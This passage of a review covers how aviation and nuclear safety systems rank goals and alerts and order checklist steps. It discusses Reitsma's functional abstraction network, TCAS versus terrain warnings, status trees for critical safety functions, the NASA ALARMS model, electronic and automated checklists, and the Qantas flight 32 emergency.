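Endsley's hierarchy shows what pilots are trying to achieve, but a designer also needs to know which goals a particular failure threatens. Reitsma (2025), in *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, maps these links in what he calls a Functional Abstraction Network. Each node pairs a goal with a process that serves it. The process controls some commodity, such as money, passengers' health or the airspace open to the aircraft, which other parts of the network can increase or reduce. A designer can trace down from a goal to see how it is achieved, or up from a process to see why it is needed.

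Reitsma found that almost everything on board affects the goals through two commodities, space and path. Space is where the aircraft can go, and a path is a route through it, including height, speed and time. Terrain removes space permanently, while storms and closed airspace remove it temporarily. A clearance from air traffic control adds space, as does a working anti-icing system, which lets the aircraft fly through certain clouds.

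A designer can use this map to trace the consequences of the hydraulic leak. In the Boeing 737 failure that Reitsma simulated, the crew had to lower the landing gear by gravity and could not raise it again. The lowered gear increases drag and therefore fuel consumption, which puts some airports out of range. If the crew's chosen runway then closes, they may have no other within range. Reitsma criticises current alerts for focusing on the state of equipment, such as the quantity of hydraulic fluid, when pilots need to know what they can no longer do.

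Reitsma names five values that an airline tries to protect: safety, compliance with rules, schedule, comfort and cost. He ranks safety first, then compliance, then reaching the intended destination, and then comfort and cost. This agrees with what Endsley's pilots said about safety and legality, though Reitsma allows for exceptions. A crew in an emergency may break a noise restriction to save the aircraft, which he compares to crossing a street against a red light when the need is great enough. His ranking therefore settles most conflicts but leaves some to the pilot's judgement. He used the analysis to work out what a pilot must monitor and decide, and then built displays from it.

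### Windshear, terrain and traffic

Some conflicts leave no time for judgement, so designers resolve them in advance. The 23-rank scheme for terrain-warning equipment that the FAA reproduces covers terrain and windshear alerts as well as routine callouts. A few of its ranks are:

| Rank | Alert | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reactive windshear warning | The aircraft is already in windshear |
| 2–4 | Three terrain warnings | The aircraft is sinking or closing on the ground too fast, or has too little clearance |
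| 7 | Forward-looking terrain warning | There is high ground ahead |
| 8 | Predictive windshear warning | There is windshear ahead |
| 20 | Predictive windshear caution | There may be windshear ahead, with less urgency |

The scheme ranks windshear above terrain when the aircraft is already in it, but below terrain when it is still ahead. An aircraft in windshear may be losing speed or height by the second, whereas a crew with windshear ahead has a little time. The FAA advises designers to consider how fast and how urgently the crew must respond, what other cues they have, and what could happen if they do not act.

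Traffic alerts, which come from a separate collision-avoidance system, have no number in this list. The system issues traffic advisories, which prompt the crew to look for a nearby aircraft, and resolution advisories, which direct them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) explains what happens when these messages compete with other warnings.

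Suppose an airliner is descending through cloud towards a ridge, with another aircraft close above it:

1. The collision-avoidance system detects the other aircraft and calls for a descent.
2. The terrain system detects the ridge and calls "Pull up".
3. The collision-avoidance system immediately stops its voice messages and switches to a mode in which it cannot recommend a manoeuvre.
4. The crew, who now hear only the terrain warning, climb.
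5. Ten seconds after the terrain warning ends, the collision-avoidance system can recommend manoeuvres again.

A stall or windshear warning silences traffic messages in the same way. Presumably the ground takes precedence over traffic because the other aircraft can move out of the way, and its crew may still receive an instruction to do so if it has the same equipment. Designers also apply this priority before any conflict arises. The collision-avoidance system does not recommend a descent when the aircraft is below about 1,100 feet above the ground, or any manoeuvre when it is below about 1,000 feet.

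This arrangement spares pilots from hearing "Descend" and "Pull up" together. However, the absence of a resolution advisory, which is normally some evidence that no collision is imminent, is no evidence during a terrain warning, because the system would be silent either way. Pilots who do not know the priority rule could wrongly take that silence as a sign that no collision is imminent.

### Critical safety functions in nuclear plants

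Nuclear reactor operators usually have more time than pilots in windshear, but they may face many more alarms and may not know what has gone wrong. In a pressurised-water reactor, water at high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so an emergency shutdown, or trip, does not end the danger.

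Corcoran, Porter and colleagues (1981) described the operator's job in terms of safety functions, which are groups of actions that prevent the core from melting or limit the release of radiation. They proposed these as a hierarchy for protecting the plant. Many pressurised-water reactors use a set of six critical safety functions, in this order:

1. Subcriticality: keep the chain reaction stopped.
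2. Core cooling: keep the fuel from overheating.
3. Heat sink: carry heat away through the steam generators.
4. Integrity: protect the reactor vessel from cracking, which rapid cooling under high pressure can cause.
5. Containment: keep radioactive material inside the building.
6. Inventory: keep the right amount of water in the reactor system.

Each function has a status tree, a branching series of questions about instrument readings that leads to a colour. Green means the function is satisfied, and yellow, purple (orange at many plants) and red mark increasingly serious threats. In the operator study notes *EOP-CFST-1 — Critical Safety Function Status Trees*, operators evaluate the trees continuously after a trip, and each colour other than green leads to a procedure for restoring that function. When the main coolant pumps have stopped, the notes classify core cooling as red if the five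 hottest temperature sensors above the core read more than 700°F (371°C) and the water-level instrument reads 39 per cent or less.

Suppose operators are following a procedure for a leak when the trees show purple for core cooling and red for heat sink. They restore the heat sink first, because any red function takes precedence over any purple one. If core cooling also turns red, they switch to it, because it comes earlier in the list. Operators rank the functions by how badly each is threatened and use the fixed order only to break ties.

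Operators would have to interpret an alarm list before it could guide them this way. A burst pipe and a valve stuck open set off different alarms, but either can leave the core short of cooling water. With the status trees, operators can begin to restore cooling before they know which of the two has happened. They still depend on accurate instruments, and a faulty level reading could send them to the wrong procedure.

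### Strict priority and expected loss

Under strict priority, an operator chooses whatever is best for the highest-ranked goal, and considers the next goal only if two options are equally good for the first. The alternative is to weigh all the goals together. For each option, one multiplies the probability of every bad outcome by how bad it would be and adds up the results:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

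where each p is the probability of an outcome and each L is the loss if it happens. The operator then chooses the option with the lowest total.

The two rules can disagree about where an airliner should land after its crew smell smoke over an ocean. In this example, the smell comes from the galley and fades after the crew cut the power to an oven, but a fire could still be burning behind a panel. An island airport is one hour away, but it has a short runway and a violent crosswind. A large airport with calm weather is two and a half hours away. The probabilities and losses below are invented for illustration. There is a 2 per cent chance that a fire is still burning. If so, it has a 30 per cent chance of destroying the aircraft within an hour and a 60 per cent chance within two and a half. Losing the aircraft in flight counts as a loss of 100, and a serious runway accident as 50.

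| | Island airport | Distant airport |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the aircraft to fire | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Expected loss from fire | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of a serious runway accident | 2% | 0.01% |
| Expected loss from landing | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| Total expected loss | 1.6 | About 1.2 |

If the crew strictly ranks escaping a possible fire above landing in good conditions, they will fly to the island, because the shorter flight halves the fire risk. But the difficult landing there adds more risk than the shorter flight removes, so they would choose the distant airport if they weighed expected losses instead.

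If the smoke returned, the crew would have reason to raise their estimate of the chance of fire. When that estimate is above about 3.3 per cent, the island has the lower expected loss and the two rules agree. They also agree if the crew considers a runway accident only a quarter as bad as losing the aircraft in flight, because the total for the island then falls to 1.1, just below the total for the distant airport.

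That sensitivity is the main argument against weighing. Nobody in a smoky cockpit knows whether the chance of a hidden fire is 2 or 4 per cent, and a computer that reported such a figure might give a false impression of precision. Strict priority requires only a judgement of which option better serves the top goal, without probabilities or numerical losses. Crews can learn it beforehand and apply it quickly, and each pilot can predict what the other will do.

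The weakness of a strict ranking is that the smallest gain on the top goal outweighs any loss on the others. Applied literally, "safety first" would keep every aircraft on the ground, since every flight carries some risk. Practical rules avoid this with thresholds. Reactor operators can turn to other goals once core cooling is good enough to be rated green. Emergency checklists that tell pilots to land at the nearest *suitable* airport work similarly, because a crew can reject a short runway in a violent crosswind. Endsley's pilots combined ranking with trade-offs, putting safety and legality first in almost every case and then trading the remaining goals against one another.

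The choice of rule also affects what an aid's users can check. A pilot can see from a strict ranking that the aid chose the island because of the fire, and can object that the fire is probably out. If the aid shows only that one airport scores 1.2 and the other 1.6, she cannot tell which assumption to question.

### How ALARMS chooses what to show

*ALARMS* (Carlin, Schurr and Marecki, 2012) describes a cockpit system for NASA that weighs hazards against one another and considers the time left to deal with them. It selects which hazards to bring to the pilot's attention and which to leave to automation. The project identified 60 aircraft subsystems and 20 underlying hazards, and recorded the most urgent alert each subsystem could issue about each hazard.

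The first step is to work out which hazards are real. One hazard may trigger alerts from several subsystems, so ALARMS combines their evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Suppose that aircraft are off their assigned altitude 1 per cent of the time. Two independent systems each detect 90 per cent of these deviations and give a false alert 5 per cent of the time when there is no deviation. An alert from one system raises the probability of a deviation from 1 to 15 per cent, and a second alert, from the other system, raises it to 77 per cent. ALARMS then applies a threshold to assign each hazard a level, from nominal through advisory, caution and warning to directive.

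The next step is to plan a response with a time-dependent Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when their results and durations are uncertain. The model assigns each hazard a level of automation. At level 0, the system neither informs the pilot nor deals with the hazard. At level 1, the display gives the pilot detailed information and she handles the hazard herself. At higher levels, the automation does more and the display is less intrusive.

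Each response earns a reward if it resolves the hazard before a deadline. Carlin and colleagues assume that a response by the pilot earns more than an automated one but takes longer. In a simplified form, with one hazard, the model compares

expected reward = probability of finishing in time × reward for that response

Suppose the pilot's response is worth 10 points and the automated response 6. With 12 seconds left, she has a 90 per cent chance of finishing and the automation is almost certain to finish, so the expected rewards are 9 and about 6, and ALARMS assigns the hazard to her. With 4 seconds left, her chance falls to 30 per cent and the automation's to 90 per cent. The expected rewards are now 3 and 5.4, so the automation takes over.

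Carlin and colleagues demonstrated the full model with two hazards, bad weather at the caution level and an altitude deviation at the advisory level, and a deadline of 20 seconds. With plenty of time left, ALARMS assigned both to the pilot. Near the deadline, it calculated that she could not handle both, so it left her the weather and assigned the automation the altitude deviation, which carried the smaller reward. When the researchers raised the reward for correcting the altitude, the model reversed these assignments. When they changed the phase of flight from cruise to landing, where they assumed the pilot would work less efficiently, the automation took over sooner.

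The rewards therefore rank the goals, and whoever sets them decides what the pilot sees. Their effect also depends on the time left and the pilot's assumed workload, so she could not predict it as easily as a fixed order. A hazard might be shown inconspicuously because ALARMS assigns it a low probability, because the automation is handling it, or because the model's plan leaves it alone. She would need to know which before she could sensibly rely on the display. The demonstration involved only software, so it provides no evidence of how pilots would respond. Finding the best plan for two hazards took about 40 seconds, and the researchers expected to calculate plans in advance and have the aircraft look them up.

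### Crews who attended to the wrong task

Equipment that ranks goals is useful mainly if crews sometimes attend to the wrong things. Chou, Madhavan and Funk investigated how often this happens in a set of studies reprinted in Funk's *An Agent-Based Cockpit Task Management System* (1997). They defined a task as a process performed to achieve a goal, and looked for cases in which crews gave a task the wrong priority, or started or ended it at the wrong time.

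One example is Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which crashed near Miami in December 1972. The crew were preoccupied with a possible fault in a landing-gear indicator. They were flying, talking to air traffic control, diagnosing the indicator and inspecting the gear, all at once. The aircraft began a gradual descent that nobody noticed in time. The rule "aviate, navigate, communicate" puts flying first, so at least one pilot should have kept watching the altitude, regardless of the indicator.

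The researchers reviewed summaries of 324 accident reports from 1960 to 1989 and found 80 task-management errors in 76 of them (23 per cent). Of these errors, 24 were errors of priority. They then reviewed 470 incident reports that pilots and controllers had submitted to NASA's confidential reporting system, and found 349 task-management errors in 231 of them (49 per cent). Of these errors, 122 (35 per cent) were errors of priority.

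In one incident, a captain descending into Detroit was worried about a tornado watch and asked his flight engineer to get details by radio. The call interfered with the other pilot's conversation with approach control and delayed the engineer's checklist. The captain had set the wrong course for the runway, flew through the approach path twice and landed anyway. His concern about the weather was reasonable, but at that moment it displaced the more important goal of flying the approach.

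Errors of priority may be more common than these counts suggest, because a crew who start one task late have often given too much attention to another. But the percentages do not show how often airline crews in general make such errors. The researchers had asked for incident reports on engine emergencies, flight towards terrain, and approach and landing, and the rate varied from 19 per cent for engine emergencies to 54 per cent for flight towards terrain. They also knew how each event had ended when they judged the errors. Crews on uneventful flights may neglect important tasks just as often without causing an incident.

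A laboratory experiment avoided the problem of hindsight but was very small. Eight people, mostly engineering students with no flying experience, flew a simplified simulated airliner on networked personal computers while faults appeared in its systems. The researchers gave participants a point for turning first to the more important task and took one away when they did not. Participants prioritized less well when the flight demanded more looking, handling and thinking. They also did worse when more simultaneous tasks were combined with a more complicated route. If this holds for professional pilots, they are most likely to lose track of their priorities when they are busiest.

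Chou, Madhavan and Funk recommended a computer aid that would keep track of the crew's tasks, calculate each task's priority and remind the crew of any they were neglecting. They warned that an aid that added to the crew's mental work could make matters worse. Funk's group later built one, the AgendaManager, and tested it with airline pilots in a simulator that reproduced part of their job. Funk reports that it helped them manage their tasks.

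### Does a ranking change trust?

That result concerns performance, and there is almost no evidence about whether ranking goals affects trust. None of the studies in this section compared trust between operators who saw a ranking and those who did not, or tested whether a ranking helped operators recognise bad advice. Endsley and colleagues list trust in automation among the factors pilots consider when deciding how much of the flying to automate, but they did not measure it. Reitsma noticed that some pilots avoided airports his displays had marked in colour without fully understanding the reason, which suggests over-reliance on colour coding rather than on a ranking of goals.

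A visible ranking of goals might help a pilot notice when an aid is pursuing the wrong one, such as saving fuel while the cabin is filling with smoke. It might also make poor advice look more carefully considered than it is. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to give two groups the same advice, show the ranking to only one of them, and include cases in which the ranking is wrong.

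In the smoke example, a pilot might trust the aid's estimate of the fire risk but not its ranking of the goals, so the experiment would also have to measure trust in each separately.

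## Ordered actions and electronic checklists

Once a crew know which problem to deal with first, they have to work out what to do about it. An ordered action set, such as the checklist for a hydraulic leak, lists actions in the order the crew should do them. Designers can write such a list fairly easily for a single fault. This is much harder when one fault sets off others, because a dozen alerts may then have one cause, and the right action for one fault may be wrong for another.

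### Turning a cascade of faults into a sequence

On a Boeing 737, each engine drives a generator that supplies part of the aircraft's electrical system. If one generator fails, automatic switches normally let the other supply both parts. In *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) simulated a flight on which the left generator's drive shaft failed and the switches did not work. The autopilot disconnected, and within about four seconds alerts had also appeared for fuel pumps, a hydraulic pump, sensor heaters, window heating and the anti-skid brakes. The pilot had 12 checklists to complete.

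The first job is to find the primary fault, the one that caused the others. Only the drive shaft and the switches had failed, while the pumps and heaters were undamaged but had no electricity. A designer can program a computer to look for the primary fault by recording what each item needs to work. If everything that has stopped shares one power supply, and everything with another supply still works, a loss of power is a far better explanation than unrelated failures. If each item fails by itself on 1 flight in 10,000, three particular items would fail independently on the same flight only once in a trillion flights.

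The computer can then suppress the side effects. The umbrella message for an engine failure does this for alerts. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) describes how the Boeing 777 does the same for procedures, by holding back the checklists for faults that merely follow from another fault. When related failures call for conflicting actions, the 777 collects the correct steps in a single list. However, suppression can also hide an unrelated fault. If a fuel pump happened to break at the same moment, it would look like another effect of the power loss, and the crew might not find out until they restored the power and the pump stayed off.

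The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013) explains how ECAM, Airbus's message and checklist system, orders failures on the A380. ECAM sorts them into three levels by their effect on safety and displays the most important procedure first. Airbus expects the crew to finish each procedure before starting the next, unless a more urgent failure interrupts it. If a message disappears, the crew can treat the warning as no longer applicable and stop the procedure. Less important procedures wait in a queue that may be too long to fit on the screen.

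The steps within a procedure also have an order. Reitsma reproduces the 737 checklist for a leak of hot air from a duct. The first step is to close a valve between the left and right halves of the system. This helps whichever side is leaking, so the crew can do it before they know the source. The next step depends on which warning light is on. If only the right light is on, the crew switch off the right air-conditioning unit and then the air supply from the right engine. If only the left light is on, they skip to a later step. One list can cover several faults this way, provided that the crew read the lights correctly.

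Irreversible steps need more protection. The 737's checklist for a generator drive fault includes disconnecting the drive from the engine, and only maintenance staff can reconnect it. *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist* (Linskens, 2020) shows that the checklist warns pilots that they cannot undo this step, that a guard covers the switch, and that both pilots must agree aloud before either moves it. Lowering the landing gear by gravity after a hydraulic failure is also irreversible in flight, so crews leave it until they are preparing to land.

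Some steps are both urgent and irreversible. An engine's fire-extinguisher bottle works only once, but a fire may spread while the crew confirm it. The designer has to decide in advance how much evidence the crew should wait for.

### Singer and Dekker's comparison of four designs

Manufacturers disagree about how much of this sorting the equipment should do, as the Boeing 777 and Airbus A320 show. In *Pilot Performance During Multiple Failures*, Singer and Dekker (2000) compared four designs modelled on the 777, Saab 2000, A320 and MD-11. Eight pilots flew a total of 128 approaches and had to identify what had failed.

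The pilots were fastest and made no errors with the design that sorted the faults and guided them to the next action. They were slowest and performed worst with the design that showed every alert. Showing every alert hides nothing, but it can leave a pilot to trace a dozen alerts back to their cause herself during an approach, when she has little attention to spare.

The experiment was small. If the approaches were divided equally, each design had 32, and a design with no errors in 32 approaches could still have a true error rate of up to about 9 per cent. The uncertainty is greater because the same eight pilots flew all the approaches. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the error-free design reduces errors than that it eliminates them.

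In earlier interviews, pilots had said they disliked this kind of guidance, so an airline that chose its equipment based on pilots' preferences might have rejected the design that helped them most. Pilots can also dislike guidance without distrusting it, because they may believe that the computer usually picks the right fault and still want to make the choice themselves.

Singer and Dekker measured fault identification but not trust. To find out whether pilots judge such guidance or simply follow it, an experimenter would need to include approaches on which the display guided them to the wrong fault.

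### What electronic checklists prevent

Some electronic checklists, including the 777's, use sensors to confirm that the crew have done a step. Boorman, who worked for Boeing, identified 15 kinds of error that crews make with paper checklists. The 777's version prevents or reduces 14 of them, including these:

| Error with a paper checklist | Feature of the 777's electronic checklist |
|---|---|
| Skipping a step | A box marks the next incomplete step, and "checklist complete" does not appear until every step is done |
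| Losing one's place after an interruption | The checklist reopens at the same place |
| Moving the wrong switch | The step does not turn green |
| Opening the wrong checklist for a fault | The fault message puts the right checklist in the queue |
| Following the wrong branch | The box moves to the next step in the correct branch |
| Forgetting a step meant for later | The step reappears in the approach or landing checklist |

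The remaining error is failing to open a routine checklist at all, which the 777's software does not prevent.

Such errors have contributed to accidents. In Houston in 1996, the captain of a DC-9 read through a checklist during the approach but missed the item that sets the hydraulic pumps to high flow. The flaps did not extend normally, the landing gear did not come down, and he landed the aircraft on its belly. Everyone got out safely. In Detroit in 1987, the crew of an MD-80 skipped the taxi checklist, the only one that included setting the flaps, and went on to the next. The warning that should have sounded on take-off did not work. The aircraft crashed, killing 154 people on board and two on the ground. If the crew had asked an electronic system for the next checklist, it would have displayed the taxi checklist, with the flaps still marked as incomplete.

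Boorman then estimated how many accidents electronic checklists might have prevented. From several hundred accidents between late 1978 and 2001, he selected 81 for careful analysis. For each, he and a colleague estimated

probability of prevention = probability that a checklist error occurred × probability that the electronic checklist would have prevented the accident

If they thought there was a 60 per cent chance of an error in an accident, and a 50 per cent chance that the electronic checklist would have prevented it, that accident added 0.3 to the total. The total for the 777's version was 15.2 accidents. For a simpler version with no link to the aircraft's sensors or alerts, it was 8.3, so the link accounted for nearly half of the benefit. For a hypothetical version that also alerted crews to an unfinished take-off or landing checklist, it was 19.5.

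These totals are informed guesses. Both analysts worked for Boeing, one designing the electronic checklist and the other teaching pilots to use it, and Boorman acknowledges that they were not unbiased. They also knew how each flight had ended.

More importantly for trust, nearly all the errors on Boorman's list are failures to follow the right checklist. An electronic checklist makes crews follow the list more closely, which helps only when the list suits the situation.

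### Letting the aircraft carry out the steps

A computer that can sense whether a pilot has moved a switch could, with suitable hardware, move the switch itself. Reitsma estimated how much of a crew's work this would save by classifying all 1,626 items in the 159 checklists of a Boeing 737-800 handbook. He judged that 39 per cent could be automated, including timed waits and instructions to go to another checklist. This would shorten the average checklist from 6.5 items to 4. Sensors could also be used to determine which condition applies at 175 of the 209 points where pilots must decide this themselves.

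Reitsma deliberately limited his candidates to steps that protect the aircraft or its passengers, or keep its systems working as well as possible, without directly changing how it flies. He left thrust, flaps, landing gear, speed brakes and trim to the pilot, who might have to take over from the autopilot and would need to know how they were set. He also cautioned that removing 39 per cent of the items would not necessarily save 39 per cent of the time, since a pilot may take longer to read a note than to move a switch.

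Linskens and colleagues tested a checklist of this kind with 12 airline pilots in a simulator. Six used a copy of the Boeing 787's electronic checklist. The other six used an automated version. When the pilot pressed a button, the computer carried out the steps it could, taking half a second for each switch. A bar showed its progress, and the pilot could stop it at any time. Pilots still handled irreversible steps, guarded switches and anything both pilots must confirm. Each pilot dealt with the drive-shaft failure and with a hydraulic leak while also answering radio calls.

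| Median time | Ordinary electronic checklist | Automated checklist | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In checklists, drive-shaft failure | 12 min 9 s | 8 min 21 s | 31.3% |
| In checklists, hydraulic leak | 5 min 22 s | 3 min 7 s | 42.0% |
| To choose an airport, drive-shaft failure | 7 min 55 s | 3 min 53 s | 50.9% |
| To choose an airport, hydraulic leak | 5 min 29 s | 2 min 38 s | 52.0% |

The total time pilots took to finish all the checklists, including interruptions and thinking time, fell by 27.7 and 31.0 per cent, though neither reduction was statistically significant. Linskens and colleagues report the reductions in the table as significant, but their figures correspond to a one-sided test, which is used to check only whether automation saves time. With six pilots in each group, none of the four reductions would be significant in the usual two-sided test. The pilots with the automated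 version were also nine years younger on average and may have been more comfortable with touchscreens. Automation very probably does save time, because a computer can move ten switches in five seconds, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

The researchers had expected automation to make the work feel easier, but it did not. For the drive-shaft failure, the median rating of mental effort, on a scale from 0 to 150, was 50 with automation and 37.5 without it, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Ratings of how well pilots understood the situation did not differ significantly either. Perhaps the pilots did about the same amount of thinking in less time.

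All the pilots who used the automated version wanted more feedback about what it had done. The designers had kept the display brief because they assumed pilots could work out which switches had moved. Some pilots spent time checking the panels. A list that hides completed steps is quicker to read but gives the pilot less evidence for deciding whether to trust the result.

The experiment could not show whether the pilots' trust was well placed. The researchers told them to complete the checklists through the automation, so their use of it does not measure how much they would have chosen to rely on it. Neither scenario tested whether the pilots would notice if the computer moved the wrong switch.

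### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, as it climbed out of Singapore. Fragments cut more than 600 wires and punctured the fuel tanks in the left wing. Computers that search for a primary fault rely on faults spreading along known connections, such as a power supply that several pumps share, but flying fragments can damage systems that are not connected. The ATSB found that several fragments on different courses had damaged both main systems and their backups, and that the damage exceeded what regulators' models had predicted.

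The first message on the ECAM display reported that a turbine in the second engine was overheating. The procedure was to reduce the engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During the wait, a fire warning appeared for a second or two and vanished. The overheating procedure then returned and the 30 seconds began again. The crew shut the engine down and tried to discharge both its fire-extinguisher bottles, but received no confirmation that either had worked.

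Because the aircraft was still controllable and had plenty of fuel, the crew decided to circle near Singapore while they worked through the messages. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, estimated in Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2012) that there were more than 120 checklists. The initial procedures took about 50 minutes. Some fuel procedures reappeared after the crew had finished them, because one of the steps, resetting the computer that measures the fuel, recalled them.

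The crew soon began to doubt the list and wondered whether ECAM itself was malfunctioning. The burst engine was on the left, where the damage had affected the "green" hydraulic system, but ECAM also reported faults in the "yellow" system, which depends on the two engines on the right. The crew compared the messages with diagrams of the engines and hydraulics and discussed them. They eventually concluded that ECAM was probably working, and carried out the yellow-system procedure.

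They were more sceptical about fuel. They had started one fuel transfer as part of the engine-failure procedure, but when further fuel messages appeared, they decided against any more because they did not know whether the system was intact. At one stage they kept the fuel diagram open for eight minutes. Their trust seems to have been specific, in Lee and See's terms, since they accepted the computer's hydraulic procedures but not everything it proposed for the fuel.

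Accounts differ on whether the crew were right to doubt it. Airbus told the ATSB that every message was valid because it reflected a real condition. De Crespigny, replying to a reader on *QF32 Book* (2012), a page of his website, says that many of the checklists were wrong because of failed sensors and faulty logic. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a message can correctly report that the tanks are out of balance while the procedure attached to it is written for undamaged pipes. But Airbus and de Crespigny seem to disagree about the sensors. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and had overwritten this part of the flight, so the ATSB had to reconstruct it from other data and the crew's memories.

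About every ten minutes, de Crespigny told Flight Safety Australia, the crew also reviewed the fuel and considered abandoning the checklists and landing. He would have landed immediately if the wing had been on fire. The ATSB later found that there had been a brief fire inside a fuel tank, which went out by itself. The decision to stay in the air was reasonable given what the crew knew, but it could have been fatal if the fire had lasted longer.

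Before landing, the pilots rehearsed at 4,000 feet, slowing the aircraft to check that they could still control it. They touched down an hour and 50 minutes after take-off and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

The flight shows that a crew can use a very long list and still exercise their own judgement, but this crew had extra help. Besides the two pilots needed to fly the aircraft, the cockpit held a relief pilot and two pilots who were there to conduct checks. The extra pilots made announcements and inspected the damage from the cabin. The ATSB thought two pilots would probably have managed in a similar way, although they might have taken longer or dropped less important tasks.

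### When the list no longer fits

Critics of ordered lists worry that operators will keep following them when they no longer fit the situation. A well-organised list can still rest on a wrong assumption, and a pilot busy completing steps may not question it. Features that prevent her from skipping necessary steps may also discourage her from skipping harmful ones. Automation could make this worse by carrying out a step before she has thought about it. The pilots who stalled after following wrong icing commands made a similar mistake with a single instruction.

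Linskens and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. After the drive-shaft failure, the checklist instructed pilots to land at the nearest suitable airport. The only usable type of approach at the nearest airport relied on area navigation equipment, and some airlines prohibit such approaches after this failure. Nine of the 12 pilots chose that airport. None of the 12 considered whether the approach was still allowed, even those whose own airlines prohibited it. They had followed the word "nearest" without fully considering what "suitable" required. The mistake was equally common with both checklists, so automation did not cause it, but pilots did not use the time that automation saved to look into the question either.

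One reply to this objection is that good lists are less rigid. They branch according to conditions, and pilots using the 787's electronic checklist can override a step or change the order of the checklists, although they are usually advised not to. This flexibility is valuable, but a branch can deal only with a condition that its designer foresaw, and nobody had foreseen the pattern of damage on the Qantas flight. An override helps only if the pilot has already noticed that something is wrong.

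A stronger reply is that crews without a well-ordered list also make mistakes, and probably more of them. The pilots in Singer and Dekker's study did worst when they had to sort the faults themselves, and the accidents Boorman discusses include many in which crews left out steps that would have saved them. Whether crews should always follow the list depends on how often it fits the emergency. Suppose, using invented figures, that crews who always follow it go wrong in 2 per cent of the emergencies it fits and 60 per cent of those it does not, while crews who work without it go wrong in 15 per cent of either kind. Following the list is then the better policy if it fits more than about 78 per cent of emergencies. A single dramatic case of a wrong checklist therefore cannot settle the argument. The example also suggests that the answer may differ between common failures, which designers have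 studied thoroughly, and rare combinations.

Crews can follow the list while questioning some steps more than others. If a pilot wrongly switches off a hydraulic pump, she can usually switch it on again, so it makes sense to follow the list quickly. But if she pumps fuel into a leaking tank, she may never get it back. The Qantas crew accordingly puzzled over fuel for much longer than they would have in a routine failure. The automated checklist applied the same principle by leaving irreversible steps to the pilot.

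Designers can also help crews decide when to stop. On the Qantas flight, the crew could not see how many procedures remained. *Technical Lessons from QF32* (2015), also on de Crespigny's website, recommends displaying the total, as in "2 of 10", which Airbus has since done on the A350. A crew who know that eight procedures remain can estimate how long they will take and compare that with the fuel left. The page also recommends making alarms less insistent while a crew are working through a checklist, so that each new fault does not interrupt their thinking.

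Reitsma's idea of telling pilots what they can no longer do could help with problems like the one with the navigation approach. A pilot who reads that an electrical supply has failed must remember which equipment it powers, which approaches need that equipment and her airline's rules. If the checklist listed the approach as unavailable, she would not have to work this out herself, though she would depend on the designers having done so correctly.

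As his own safeguard, De Crespigny never acted on a single indication. Before carrying out a procedure, his crew looked for signs in related systems that the fault was real. This check takes time, and it works only if the second indication comes from a different source, because two messages that depend on the same broken sensor will match and both be wrong.

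## Agreement between warnings, checklists and instruments

De Crespigny looked for a second sign before acting because information seems to deserve more trust when it agrees with other information. Consistency, in this sense, is agreement among what a warning indicates, what the checklist prescribes and what the operator can see or work out. It can break down in four places:

| What should agree | Example of a mismatch |
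|---|---|
| A warning and its checklist | A low oil-pressure message leads the crew to the oil-pressure checklist, but the pressure is low because the engine has stopped |
| Two warnings | A stall warning and an overspeed warning sound together, so the aircraft seems to be flying both too slowly and too fast |
| A warning and the instruments | A hydraulic caution comes on while the pressure gauge reads normal |
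| Advice and the operator's own solution | A collision-avoidance system calls for a climb when the pilot would have turned away |

In the last example, the system and the pilot may both be right, because one problem can have two good solutions. In the other mismatches, something has failed or someone has misread it.

### Checklists that did not fit the emergency

The oil-pressure example comes from NASA research. Burian's *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* compares what checklist designers expect of crews with what crews do. It draws on interviews with more than 50 crew members who had experienced emergencies or other abnormal events, observations of a similar number of pilots in simulator training, and checklists from over 30 manufacturers and airlines.

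In simulators, pilots often responded to the low-pressure message with the low-pressure checklist when they needed the engine-failure checklist. Designers usually give a checklist the same name as its alert so that crews can find it quickly. A crew can tell from the matching names that they have the right checklist for the message, but not whether the message describes the underlying fault. Burian recommends that checklists direct crews to further cues that distinguish similar faults. In this case, checking the engine's speed would probably be enough to tell the two faults apart.

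Some crews found no checklist for their situation. In March 2000, as a Boeing 737-700 climbed through 1,000 feet, two alerts came on because the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The captain's readings later disappeared, and he found nothing that applied in the emergency and abnormal checklists. The weather was good and the crew returned safely to the airport, where mechanics found damage to an external vane that supplied data for the captain's displays. Burian argues that designers should work through what happens when a computer receives wrong information, as it did on this flight.

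Other checklists suited the fault but were too long for the time available. In 1998, the crew of Swissair flight 111 noticed an unusual smell about 20 minutes before their aircraft crashed into the ocean. Canadian investigators estimated that the smoke and fire checklists could have taken 30 minutes or more to complete. Burian suggests building exits into such checklists, for example an instruction to abandon the list and concentrate on landing if the situation is out of control.

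Going beyond a checklist can also be dangerous. In 2000, the crew of Alaska Airlines flight 261 finished every relevant checklist but still had trouble with the stabilizer (tailplane). They kept trying to fix it themselves, which seems to have made the aircraft harder to control, and it crashed into the Pacific.

These cases show how mismatches arise, but not how often. For *Cockpit Checklists* (1993), Degani and Wiener watched airline crews use routine checklists on ordinary flights and interviewed pilots. Some pilots ran several items together or answered from memory, and a pilot who expected to find a control in its usual position could "see" it there when it was somewhere else. A pilot's answer of "set" is therefore weak evidence that anyone has looked. This is only indirect evidence about emergencies, but it suggests that a completed checklist can appear to agree with the state of the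 aircraft when it does not.

### Pilots who overrode collision alerts

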